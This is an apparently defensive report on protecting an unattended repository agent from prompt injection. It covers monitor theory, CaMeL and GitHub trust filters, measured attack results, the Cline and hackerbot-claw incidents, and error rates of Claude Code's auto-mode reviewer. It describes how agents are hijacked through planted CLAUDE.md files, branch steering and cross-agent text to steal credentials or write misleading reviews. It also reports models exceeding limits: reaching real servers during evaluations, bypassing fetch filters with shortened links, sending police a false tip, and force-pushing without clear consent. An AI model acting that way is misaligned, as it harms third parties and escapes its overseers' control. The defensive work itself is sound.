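Computer scientists call such policies safety properties. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since a monitor may detect a violation that it cannot prevent.

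| Policy for the overnight agent | Safety property? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never start a release before the tests pass | Yes | The forbidden step is visible when the agent attempts it |
| Never post publicly after reading a private file | Yes | The monitor only has to remember whether the agent has read one |
| Label every new issue eventually | No | The agent might still do it later |
| Label every new issue within an hour | Yes | The violation shows when the hour ends, though stopping the agent then doesn't label the issue |
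| Reveal nothing about private security reports in public comments | No | It depends on what the agent would have written if the reports had been different |

The last policy concerns information flow, and a monitor can only approximate it with a stricter rule. Schneider's example forbids a program to send any message after it has read a file, which prevents it from leaking the file's contents but also blocks every harmless message from then on. Blocking more actions never breaks a safety property, so a monitor that blocks everything satisfies them all. A team therefore has to measure both what the monitor stops and how much work the agent still completes.

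Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, used a proof checker to establish when a rule like Schneider's is enough for an agent whose plan is fixed before it reads anything untrusted. The monitor must withdraw every tool that an injected instruction could call, no later than the first untrusted read, and never restore any of them. An attacker can then learn only what the same agent would have revealed if its model ignored injections. The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single call, that secrets don't affect when the model obeys an injection, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. If the monitor withdraws the tools even slightly after the first read, an injected call can run before they are withdrawn.

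The overnight agent could finish its updates, give up its change-request tool, and only then read the issues. But it has to apply labels after reading the issues, so it can't give up every tool. Dongol's proofs also cover only leaks, but a malicious label or change request does harm without revealing anything.

### Separating untrusted text from the choice of action

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs meant to ensure that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input cannot trigger any action with harmful consequences.

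| Pattern | How it works | What it leaves open or gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | The agent can't react to anything it finds |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of calls before reading untrusted text | An injection can alter the content of a planned call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A document can get itself misclassified |
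| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and a second model without tools reads untrusted text | An injection can change the answers the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and other models | An injection can alter the data that passes through the program |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | A hostile request can still influence the first step |

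Map-reduce suits the labelling job. The maintainers could give each issue to a separate model that must return one of six labels, and ordinary code would apply the label. If an issue contained text that hijacked the model, the attacker could control only which of the six labels that issue received.

Writing code is much harder to protect. In the safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider for a coding agent, a second model converts outside documentation into a strictly formatted list of functions, for example with names of at most 30 characters. The coding agent never receives the explanations or examples, which are often what a programmer needs most. The researchers doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, and recommend building agents for specific applications instead.

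Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quicker test. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in a session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

The overnight agent as first described has all three, since it reads strangers' issues, can reach the release workflow and changes the project. Without access to releases or anything private, it would have only the first and third. Meta's example of an internal coding agent gives up the first instead. It can change production systems, but a filter limits its reading to material from authors the company trusts, and a person can review anything wrongly excluded.

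If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta requires supervision through human approval or another reliable check. The approval would have to cover an exact call, because Dongol proved that if a person approves only the use of a tool, an injected call can use that approval to send private data, and the monitor then blocks the message the person meant to send. Meta concedes that the rule is hard to apply to background processes, where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective. The rule also doesn't prevent the agent's own mistakes, so an agent that follows it can still close the wrong issue.

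### CaMeL, step by step

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) in 2025. It combines the dual-LLM pattern with labels on data. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works. Suppose the maintainers want the agent to label each new issue and to propose an update if the issue blames a dependency.

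The first model, the planner, receives only this task and a description of the tools. It writes a plan in a restricted form of Python before the system fetches any issue. A simplified plan might be:

```
for issue in new_issues():
    kind = reader("Bug, question or request?", issue)
    package = reader("Which dependency is at fault?", issue)
    add_label(issue, kind)
    propose_update(package)
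```

An ordinary program, the interpreter, then runs the plan line by line. It fetches an issue and stores the text, which the planner never sees, with tags that record where it came from and who may read it.

When the plan reaches `reader`, the interpreter passes the issue to a second model, which has no tools and returns a short answer in a required form, such as a package name. The interpreter stores the answer with a tag showing that it came from a stranger's issue. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models such tags mathematically. In its model, an address extracted from an untrusted email stays untrusted wherever the program uses it.

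Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small Python function that someone wrote in advance. The policy allows or denies the call based on the tool, the arguments and their tags. Here the maintainers could write a rule that when a package name comes from an issue, the agent may propose an update only if the package is already in the library's manifest.

Suppose an issue tells the agent to publish a release and add a package called `fastparse-plus`. Even if the second model follows these instructions, it can only return a wrong answer, and the plan contains no release call for that answer to trigger. If the answer is `fastparse-plus`, the policy denies the update because the name came from an issue and isn't in the manifest. The attacker can still get the issue mislabelled, or name a real dependency and cause a pointless change request.

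Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. Their system turns the plan into a diagram of every path it could take and tests this against rules such as

$$\mathbf{A}[\neg\,\text{release}\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{tests}],$$

which means that on every path ($\mathbf{A}$) there is no release until ($\mathbf{U}$) the tests have run. If some path breaks the rule, the system shows the planner that path and asks for a new plan. A faulty plan therefore fails at 02:30, before the agent has done half the work. Because the checker examines all the planned paths, it can also test rules of the "eventually" kind, which Schneider showed that a monitor can't enforce. It simplifies loops, however, and so rejects some safe plans.

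### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

Wang, Li and Tian report that CaMeL achieved provable security on 77% of the tasks in its original evaluation. That figure doesn't show how many tasks the same agent would complete without CaMeL, but later work measured the difference.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted AgentDojo so that several agents share each task. AgentDojo is a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with planted injections. The study ran 949 attacks on each of five models in each of three arrangements.

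| Model | Attacks that succeed without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | With a version for several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

Most of the average improvement comes from two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, but these were the benchmark's standard attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues point to large tests in which attackers adapted to their target and had some success against every frontier model. The main reason to use CaMeL is that its protection against new calls doesn't depend on the model recognising the attack.

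The tests used no policies, so the table measures only the protection from separating the plan from the data. The policy that caught `fastparse-plus` is a further protection that the table doesn't measure.

On a separate benchmark of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average. The drop was generally smaller for more capable models, and was 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The planner has to write code before the tools return their results, so the researchers first had to describe the exact output format of every tool.

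When CaMeL was applied to each agent separately, all the attacks that got past it worked by crossing from one agent to another. In a separate demonstration, one agent fetched job applications from a database, a second summarised them, and a third received the summary inside its instructions. The third agent therefore treated an injection in the database as part of its user's request and sent the applicants' details to an outsider. The multi-agent version of CaMeL avoids this by passing such text through a separate channel that the receiving planner can't read.

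This matters if the maintainers split the overnight agent in two. If the agent that reads issues wrote instructions for the one that updates dependencies, a stranger's text could still reach the second agent. The maintainers should pass only fixed values between the agents, such as a package name that the manifest already contains.

A fixed plan doesn't stop an attacker from influencing which of its branches an agent takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applied CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner had to prepare for many possible screens, so its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with 4 in AgentDojo. In an attack the paper calls branch steering, a fake cookie notice could make the agent take a branch that led to a malicious site. In the overnight plan, an attacker could similarly trigger a branch that closes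 duplicates by writing an issue that the second model mistakes for a duplicate of another.

Their system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading computer-use agents. Designs of this kind also struggle when the untrusted text contains the steps to follow. A common example is a bug report that explains how to reproduce the bug. The planner can't include those steps in the plan without reading the report, and reading it removes the protection.

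### Trust labels on GitHub

GitHub's Agentic Workflows uses a simpler kind of trust label. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a filter that removes untrusted items before the agent sees them. The filter gives each item one of five trust levels, based mainly on who wrote it and whether a maintainer has endorsed it.

| Level | What qualifies |
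|---|---|
| Merged | Merged change requests and commits in the default branch |
| Approved | Content from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
| Unapproved | Content from contributors, including first-time contributors |
| None | Content from anonymous users and first-time users with no history |
| Blocked | Content from users the maintainers have blocked |

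The maintainers set a minimum level in the workflow's header. If they split the overnight agent in two, they could set the agent that updates dependencies to "merged", so that no issue or comment from a stranger reaches it. The agent that labels issues is harder to protect because its job is to read issues from strangers. GitHub suggests "unapproved" for such work, but with that setting a new user's first bug report may go unlabelled.

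A maintainer can also raise the level of a single issue by adding a chosen label or, if the workflow is set up for it, an emoji reaction. A maintainer's disapproving reaction overrides any endorsement, and a block on the author overrides everything. A maintainer could endorse the day's useful issues before going to bed, and the agent would read only those at 02:30. A person would then have judged each text the agent reads, but not the actions it takes afterwards.

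The filter checks who wrote the content, not the content itself, so if someone takes over a maintainer's account, the agent will see whatever that person writes. GitHub Next also says that the system tracks the movement of private data but doesn't yet block it. The filter is much easier to add to an existing agent than CaMeL, but it doesn't protect against text that it lets through.

### The case against relying on rules written in advance

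All of these designs depend on somebody knowing beforehand what the agent should be allowed to do. Wang, Li and Tian argue that no list made at the start can contain every permission an agent will need, because the agent discovers new subtasks as it works and the systems around it change. They cite a system in which a language model wrote the safety rules and missed nearly 30% of those needed.

Many safety judgements also depend on what an action means in context. Wang, Li and Tian give the example of deleting every `.tmp` file in a project, which is harmless or disastrous depending on how the project's owner uses those files. In the library's case, an update might satisfy every rule about packages, versions and file sizes but drop support for an old operating system that half the library's users still run. A maintainer would see the problem at once, but a rule could block the update only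 if someone had anticipated the problem.

Their deepest argument is that people are the source of the intent that a safeguard is supposed to protect. "Fix this bug" doesn't tell the agent which side effects the user would accept. A more capable model can make a better guess, but it can't recover a preference that the user never expressed. They cite a study of coding tasks with missing details in which letting agents ask questions raised success by up to 74%. (That study measured finished tasks, not safety.)

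They support this with a survey of 59 academic papers and 21 production agent systems, up to April 2026.

| Kind of safeguard | Papers | Production systems |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on tools, files and networks | 4 | 16 |
| Approval during the run | 5 | 15 |
| Written rules | 13 | 14 |
| Trust labels on data | 8 | 0 |
| Automatic comparison of actions with the user's request | 5 | 0 |

Companies that built their products independently all kept people involved, and none relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe. Wang, Li and Tian treat this as a natural experiment showing that human participation is more reliable than the automated alternatives.

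Some of this is already out of date. In August 2026 Anthropic made its automatic reviewer, auto mode, the default in Claude Code, and GitHub's integrity filtering puts trust labels into a product. The zeros in the table therefore seem to reflect the situation in early 2026 more than an inability of these methods to work outside research.

### Whether the person has to be present

The argument strongly supports requiring people to set the limits. Its support for requiring them to be present during the run is much weaker, partly because Wang, Li and Tian count writing a policy or configuring a sandbox before deployment as human participation. Two of the three common safeguards in their table, limits and written rules, can rely entirely on decisions made in advance.

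The paper's own examples support the same conclusion. To show that people express intent more reliably than a model can infer it, the paper uses a rule that lets an agent read files only inside the project folder. A program can enforce that rule overnight with no one awake. The paper also recommends looking for ambiguities in a task before it starts and asking the user about them then, while the user is already thinking about the task.

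The survey counts the features that products offer but doesn't show that those features prevent harm. Many of the products are coding assistants, which naturally ask the user at the keyboard for approval. In Anthropic's tester study, people who were present and answering prompts refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands.

Wang, Li and Tian describe an incident that is better evidence for setting limits carefully. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database, which they trace to a configuration that gave the agent write access to production during a development task. A narrower configuration would have prevented the deletion even if no one was watching.

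If a system refuses whatever its rules don't allow, a permission that nobody foresaw needing is mainly a problem for usefulness. Wang, Li and Tian are right that its absence makes the agent less capable, but a maintainer can usually add it the next morning.

Judgements about meaning are harder for fixed rules, because the rules may allow the harmful action. No rule will stop the update that drops support for the old operating system, so a person has to notice it. A morning review is early enough if the agent can only propose the change.

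An urgent security fix is still the clearest case for having someone available during the run. Maintainers who decide in advance whether the system should refuse or publish such fixes overnight must do so without knowing whether a particular fix is good.

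## What built-in controls stopped in real build pipelines

A control that looks sound in a specification can fail on a real runner because an earlier step left a file on the disk or nobody changed a default. Isbarov and colleagues therefore tested controls by attacking working pipelines. For each run, their framework, GitInject, creates a temporary GitHub repository with source code, a workflow that starts an agent, and any secrets the workflow needs. It then opens a change request or issue containing the attack, and GitHub runs the workflow as it would for any project. Afterwards, GitInject checks the outcome, such as whether a token appeared in a public comment, and deletes the repository.

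The researchers tried eleven attacks on five workflows, which used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. They ran each attack five times. Not every attack applied to every workflow, so there were 23 combinations.

| Attacker's goal | Combinations tried | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Steal a credential | 10 | 5 |
| Make a code review miss a flaw | 6 | 5 |
| Find out about private repositories | 3 | 1 |
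| Run up the project's bill for the model | 4 | 4 |

The researchers compromised every provider's agent with at least one attack they rate as severe. They used the vendors' published example workflows and changed only Google's, so that the job could read the repository's secrets when a stranger opened a change request. Google documents that option with a security warning.

An attacker can put instructions in the text of a change request or in an instruction file such as `CLAUDE.md`. The file is more dangerous because a job that reviews a change request first downloads the attacker's version of the code, including any instruction file the attacker added. The harness then loads that file as though the maintainers had written it. The researchers delivered the same instructions by both routes to seven models. In 10 of 14 comparisons, the attack worked through the file and failed through the text.

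The imaginary library would face this problem if its maintainers added an agent to review incoming change requests overnight.

### What each control stopped

Nine of the eleven attacks arrive through change requests. Isbarov and colleagues ran these nine against several sets of controls. They also had the agent do five harmless review tasks under each set to see how much useful work it could still do.

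| Controls | Attacks that still succeed (of 9) | Harmless tasks completed (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Don't save the job's token on the runner | 6 | 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 | 4 |
| Remove Markdown files before the agent starts | 3 | 4 |
| All three of these | 2 | 4 |
| Let only trusted authors trigger the agent | 0 | 4 |
| All four of these | 0 | 3 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 | 4 |

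The first row is a baseline, not an estimate of how often attacks succeed, because each of the nine attacks had already worked against at least one model.

The control that gave the most benefit for the least effort is one line in the workflow file, `persist-credentials: false`. By default, the step that downloads the code saves the job's token on the runner so that later steps can use it, and this setting prevents that. It stopped three attacks and had no downside, but it protects only that token. An attack on Google's agent still got the key for the model, which the agent's own software holds.

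Restricting the agent's tools also stopped that theft, because the agent could no longer run the shell commands the theft required. Removing Markdown files, the text format that `CLAUDE.md` uses, deletes the attacker's instructions along with any real documentation in the change. Each control made one harmless task fail, presumably the same one, since only one failed when the two were combined. The researchers warn that agents are starting to load instructions from other kinds of file, which a Markdown filter would miss.

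The author filter alone protected as well as all four controls together, and it preserved one more task. The other three are still worth having because the filter does nothing about a harmful instruction file that a maintainer has already merged, and it would presumably let in an attacker who had taken over a trusted contributor's account. The filter also refuses to review strangers' changes, so the researchers recommend the other three controls for projects that want automatic reviews of outside contributions.

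Five tasks are too few to estimate how much work a real project would lose. If most of the library's change requests came from strangers, the filter would remove most of the service, regardless of the results in the table.

Two attacks got past the three cheap controls. One uses a very long change request to make the agent do a lot of expensive work. Each request cost the project $1.11, or $0.32 if the agent refused, so a hundred would cost between $32 and $111. The damage is modest, but an attacker needs only a free GitHub account. The other attack corrupts the agent's judgement.

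### Why a corrupted review gets past limits on access

In the attacks on judgement, a stranger proposes code with a subtle security flaw and persuades the reviewing agent to ignore flaws of that kind. The agent then writes an ordinary review that doesn't mention the flaw. When Isbarov and colleagues removed the instruction file that had misled Anthropic's agent and ran the agent on the same change, it reported the flaw.

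Access limits can't stop this because every command the agent runs and every address it contacts is allowed. A monitor can't catch it either, because of Schneider's conditions from the previous section. The review is wrong only in comparison with the one the agent would have written without the stranger's instructions, and a monitor can check only the review the agent did write.

Removing the agent's permission to merge gives limited protection. All four attacks on its judgement still produced a misleading review, and the credential thefts still worked. The change no longer merges automatically, so a maintainer can catch the flaw first. But the maintainer starts with a review that reports no problems, and people often follow an automated recommendation instead of checking for themselves.

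A project could also limit the damage by not treating the agent's review as approval. If a maintainer must read every outside change, a corrupted review loses some of its value as a second check but doesn't let anything through by itself.

### Newer models and the same attacks

Some models resisted attacks that worked on older ones from the same company. The figures below leave out the attack on the project's bill.

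| Model | Attacks that worked through ordinary text | Attacks that worked through an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
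| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Isbarov and colleagues couldn't determine why Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted the instruction files, because these models differ from the older ones in capability, training and perhaps the standing instructions their vendors give them. Capability alone seems an unlikely explanation, since Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model tested, obeyed both files.

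A harmful instruction file is harder for a model to resist than a suspicious comment, because the harness presents a stranger's file exactly as it presents the maintainers' own. The model has to recognise the attack from the file's instructions. A harness that did not load instruction files from unmerged changes would remove this problem for every model.

Two file attacks per model are too few to establish a trend, and the study didn't include later models such as Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.5. The attack that runs up the project's bill worked even on Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because it only requires the agent to do more of its normal work.

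### What simulators miss, and what five runs can prove

Researchers usually test agents in simulators, which intercept each tool call and return an invented result. Isbarov and colleagues compared three simulators with live runs on 69 combinations of attack, model and task. In the live runs, on GitHub, 14 of the 69 succeeded. AgentDojo, the benchmark used for the CaMeL results, missed 10 of the 14 (71%), and InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all 14. When an agent in a simulator obeys an instruction to look for a saved token, it finds nothing because no real token exists, so the simulator records a failed attack.

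InjecAgent and ToolEmu nevertheless matched the live results 80% of the time, compared with 74% for AgentDojo. Both predicted that all 69 attacks would fail, and 55 did.

These miss rates don't apply to attacks in general, because six of the ten attack tasks in the comparison depended on things that exist only on a real runner and that the simulators were not designed to include. The comparison still shows that a team can't use a good AgentDojo score to determine whether its runner exposes a credential.

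Simulators can also exaggerate the danger. AgentDojo wrongly predicted that 8 attacks would succeed, but a real sandbox or network rule blocked them. Separately, a language model suggested a way to make an official release point to unreviewed code by attacking a workflow that repairs failed tests. The attack worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account. From a stranger's account, the workflow never started because GitHub omits a piece of information that the workflow checks for. The owner had no reason to consider that omission a safeguard.

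On GitHub, every attack either succeeded in all five runs or failed in all five. This is still weak evidence about an attack that failed. If an attack fails in all $n$ runs, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for an unknown success rate, reaches up to

$$p_{\max} = \frac{z^2}{n+z^2} = \frac{1.96^2}{5+1.96^2} \approx 0.43.$$

An attack that failed five times could therefore still work up to 43% of the time, and one that succeeded five times might work only 57% of the time. Even a lower success rate would matter to a public project, because an attacker can keep trying. If attempts are independent, an attack with a 5% chance of working on each attempt has a 77% chance of failing five times in a row ($0.95^5$) and a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts ($1-0.95^{20}$).

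The researchers also reworded two of the attacks ten times each and tried every version once by each route. All 20 versions worked when delivered through instruction files and failed when delivered through ordinary text, so the results don't seem to depend on exact wording. The tests used only one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The results also depended on the platform. The same two attacks worked through instruction files on GitLab and Hugging Face, two other sites that host code. Stealing a token through ordinary text had failed on GitHub and GitLab, but it worked in all five runs on Hugging Face.

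### Why human approval is missing from the table

GitHub can require a maintainer's approval before running a workflow on an outside contributor's pull request. Isbarov and colleagues call this an effective boundary, but they consider a service that requires approval different in kind from an automatic one, so they don't count approval as a defence of an automatic service.

The distinction is less clear than it sounds, because the author filter also withholds the service from strangers, yet the table lists it as stopping all nine attacks. A better reason for leaving approval out is that its success rate would depend on the reviewer. To measure it, the researchers would have had to run a different experiment in which maintainers judged malicious change requests.

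Waiting for approval would do the library little harm, since a stranger's change can usually wait until morning for review. The maintainer would have to look for added instruction files as well as bad code. A fixed rule could hold any change that adds an instruction file, so that nobody has to remember to check.

### How many projects have working controls

The controls in GitInject take little effort to add, but many projects lack even simple ones. Of the 13,392 workflows Wang and colleagues collected, 881 had a path by which a stranger's text could reach an agent or model and then influence an action. In 362 of these (41%), a check on who could start the workflow blocked the path. The researchers' tool flagged the other 519, and the researchers confirmed by hand that 496 were exploitable. Of those, 343 had not been reported before.

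The 496 vulnerable workflows are about 3.7% of all workflows. The true share could be higher, because the researchers found 13 more vulnerable workflows in a sample of 400 alerts that only other tools had raised. It could be lower, because they judged exploitability from the workflow files and the known behaviour of the components, and GitInject showed that an attack that looks possible from such evidence may never start on GitHub.

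Most of the protection came from caller checks that vendors had built into their components. These built-in checks protected 335 of the 881 workflows, while only 56 workflows had a check that the project had written itself, and some had both. Only 21 of the 1,033 AI components that Wang and colleagues examined offered a built-in caller check. We can roughly compare components by dividing the paper's count of vulnerable workflows for each one by the number of workflows that use it.

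| Component | Offers a check on the caller | Workflows using it | Exploitable workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's `claude-code-action` | Yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |
| OpenAI's `codex-action` | Yes | 492 | 14 | 2.8% |
| Anthropic's `claude-code-base-action` | No | 227 | 20 | 8.8% |
| Google's `run-gemini-cli` | No | 244 | 31 | 12.7% |
| GitHub's `ai-inference` | No | 795 | 393 | 49.4% |

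The difference between Anthropic's two components is especially informative because both run the same company's agent. But developers may choose the base version for different jobs, so this isn't a controlled comparison. The figure for `ai-inference` may partly reflect copying. At least seven of the vulnerable workflows that maintainers later fixed or acknowledged have the same file name, which suggests a shared template.

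### The controls that Cline lacked

The default check on who can start the agent did not protect Cline, because the company had turned it off. In December 2025, Cline added a workflow in which Anthropic's agent sorted new issues. The workflow let any GitHub user start the agent and gave the agent shell access. A hijacked agent could then reach the publishing secrets through the cache it shared with the nightly release job.

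Some of the limits worked. The sorting job's token could read the code but not change it, and Cline found no unauthorised changes to its source. The flaw also did not expose the publishing credentials for Cline's JetBrains plugin, which were separate and kept in another repository. The failure was in the connection between two jobs, which a maintainer could easily miss by checking only each job's permissions.

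People made the remaining mistakes. Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, but Cline didn't act until Khan published it on 9 February. It then removed the workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong npm publishing token. A management page showed no active tokens, so the company believed it had finished. Eight days later, someone used the surviving token to publish the altered release.

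A human approval step on the release job would probably not have prevented this, because the stolen token could publish without going through Cline's pipeline. It might have kept the token from leaking, but only if a maintainer had refused a nightly release that gave no obvious sign of the planted files.

Cline's fixes were almost all preventive. It removed the sorting agent, stopped using caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials, and replaced the permanent npm token with proof of identity from the release workflow. It also now requires staff to test whether an old credential still works instead of trusting a management page.

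### An attack that ran before anyone could respond

Later that February, an account called hackerbot-claw began attacking public GitHub projects. It claimed to be an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper describe in *When an AI agent came knocking* how the campaign reached their employer, the monitoring company Datadog. Between 27 February and 2 March 2026, the account opened 16 pull requests and two issues across nine repositories in six organisations.

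One of Datadog's workflows had an ordinary scripting flaw that let a stranger run commands by giving a file a malicious name. The flaw didn't involve an agent on Datadog's side. The attacker's first command ran 17 seconds after the change request opened, and Datadog's automatic code reviewer raised an alert 16 seconds after that. The first command failed, but a second attempt 18 minutes later succeeded, and the attacker pushed a new branch and a harmless commit to the repository.

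The alert was fast but came after the command. Someone could have switched the workflow off between the two attempts, but the attack began at 5:26 a.m. UTC, and the team merged a fix about eleven hours later.

Limits set in advance kept the damage small. The job's token could write to the repository, which is too much access for a job that a stranger could hijack. But organisation-wide rules required a change request for any edit to the main branch and restricted who could create or alter release tags. Another setting prevented workflows from creating or approving change requests. The job also had no critical secrets to steal.

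The attacker then opened two issues in Datadog's main repository to try to hijack an agent based on Claude. The issues contained instructions to label every open issue and edit the file that lists code owners. The agent recognised both as attacks and continued sorting issues. Datadog concluded that even a successful hijack could not have reached sensitive secrets or added code to the repository.

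Two refusals don't show that the model would always refuse. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimates that an attacker has a 21.7% chance of hijacking Claude Opus 4.6 at least once in 100 attempts, and a 58.4% chance of hijacking the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 at least once in ten. Anyone can try again by opening another issue, so the limits outside the model matter even when it usually refuses.

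Datadog sells the monitoring product that processed its alerts, and it already had a security team and organisation-wide rules before the attack. A small volunteer project could copy the branch and tag rules more easily than it could set up a security team.

### Tests that were supposed to be offline

Anthropic's own incidents took place in evaluations and internal use, not in build pipelines, but they involved some of the same network limits. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In the tests, the models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake connected them to the real internet.

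The missing control was the network restriction, which people believed was in place. In other tests inside its own sandbox software, Anthropic found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox's boundary, but did find configuration mistakes that models had used.

Checking records afterwards was slow and incomplete. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the four incidents. The company did not find the fourth, which dated from January, until August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as serious.

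In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less severe behaviour on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. A shortened link hides its destination from a filter that checks only the address as written.

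Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. But a message can't be fully undone once an outsider has read it, and Loupia (2026), in *Anthropic coupe l’accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests*, reports that in one test Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and that nobody noticed for two months.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. This blunt preventive control rules out tests that need the live web, but it means nobody has to decide which websites or forms are safe for the model to use.

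The earlier mistake shows that such a control also needs to be tested. Before the library's overnight agent starts, a fixed script in the same container could try to reach an address the maintainers have not allowed, and stop the job if the connection succeeds.

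## Automatic reviewers in place of an absent person

If the overnight agent proposes an action at 02:50 that no fixed rule covers, an automatic reviewer can judge it immediately. The reviewer also makes mistakes, so a team needs to know how often it is wrong and how many dangerous actions are likely to reach it.

### How auto mode reviews an action

Claude Code's auto mode reviews only some of the agent's actions. Anthropic explains that reading and searching files skip review because they change nothing. Actions that the user's own narrow rules allow also skip it. So do edits to files inside the project, because a person can inspect and reverse them later using version control. The reviewer checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

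Each review starts with a fast filter that answers only yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. If the action passes, it runs. If the filter flags it, the model examines the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the filter, so the slower check adds little overhead.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, because an agent might wrongly claim that the user had agreed to a deletion and the reviewer might accept the claim. Anthropic also withholds the tools' results because they can contain hostile instructions. A separate check scans those results and warns the agent about suspected injections. When Anthropic also gave the reviewer the explanations and results, it got worse at catching overeager actions. With the tool calls alone, it missed the fewest overeager actions, but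 it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

Withholding tool results from the reviewer makes some actions harder to judge. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job `abc123`, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job ID or invented it.

The reviewer is instructed to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" doesn't permit deleting a batch of them. The agent can try another way after a refusal, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry.

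According to Anthropic, the current version by default blocks production deployments and merges of change requests that no human has approved. But it lets an agent push code directly to the main branch of the repository it is working in. The maintainers would still need a branch rule on GitHub to stop the overnight agent from pushing to the library's main branch.

The reviewer also reads the project's instruction file, `CLAUDE.md`. If the maintainers used auto mode to check strangers' change requests, a stranger's `CLAUDE.md` might mislead both the agent and its reviewer.

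### The error rates from March 2026

Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and slower check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. That tradeoff makes sense for a developer who would otherwise switch the reviewer off in annoyance, but no developer is present during an unattended run. In 200 actions like those Anthropic sampled, the filter alone would wrongly block about 17 and the full system about one. A team that could choose might accept the extra blocks in unattended runs and use the stricter filter alone, since it misses less.

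The 17% miss rate is the figure that matters most for overeager agents, but it is imprecise. About 9 misses in 52 actions is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because all 52 came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. One user had said only "Clean up the PR", but the reviewer took this as consent to force-push, which overwrites a branch's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

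### What happens over ten dangerous actions

If a reviewer misses a dangerous action with probability $m$, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ dangerous actions gets through is

$$1-(1-m)^n.$$

With $m = 0.17$ and $n = 10$, this is $1 - 0.83^{10}$, or about 84%.

| Dangerous actions attempted | 17% miss rate | 5% miss rate | 1% miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 5% | 1% |
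| 3 | 43% | 14% | 3% |
| 10 | 84% | 40% | 10% |
| 20 | 98% | 64% | 18% |

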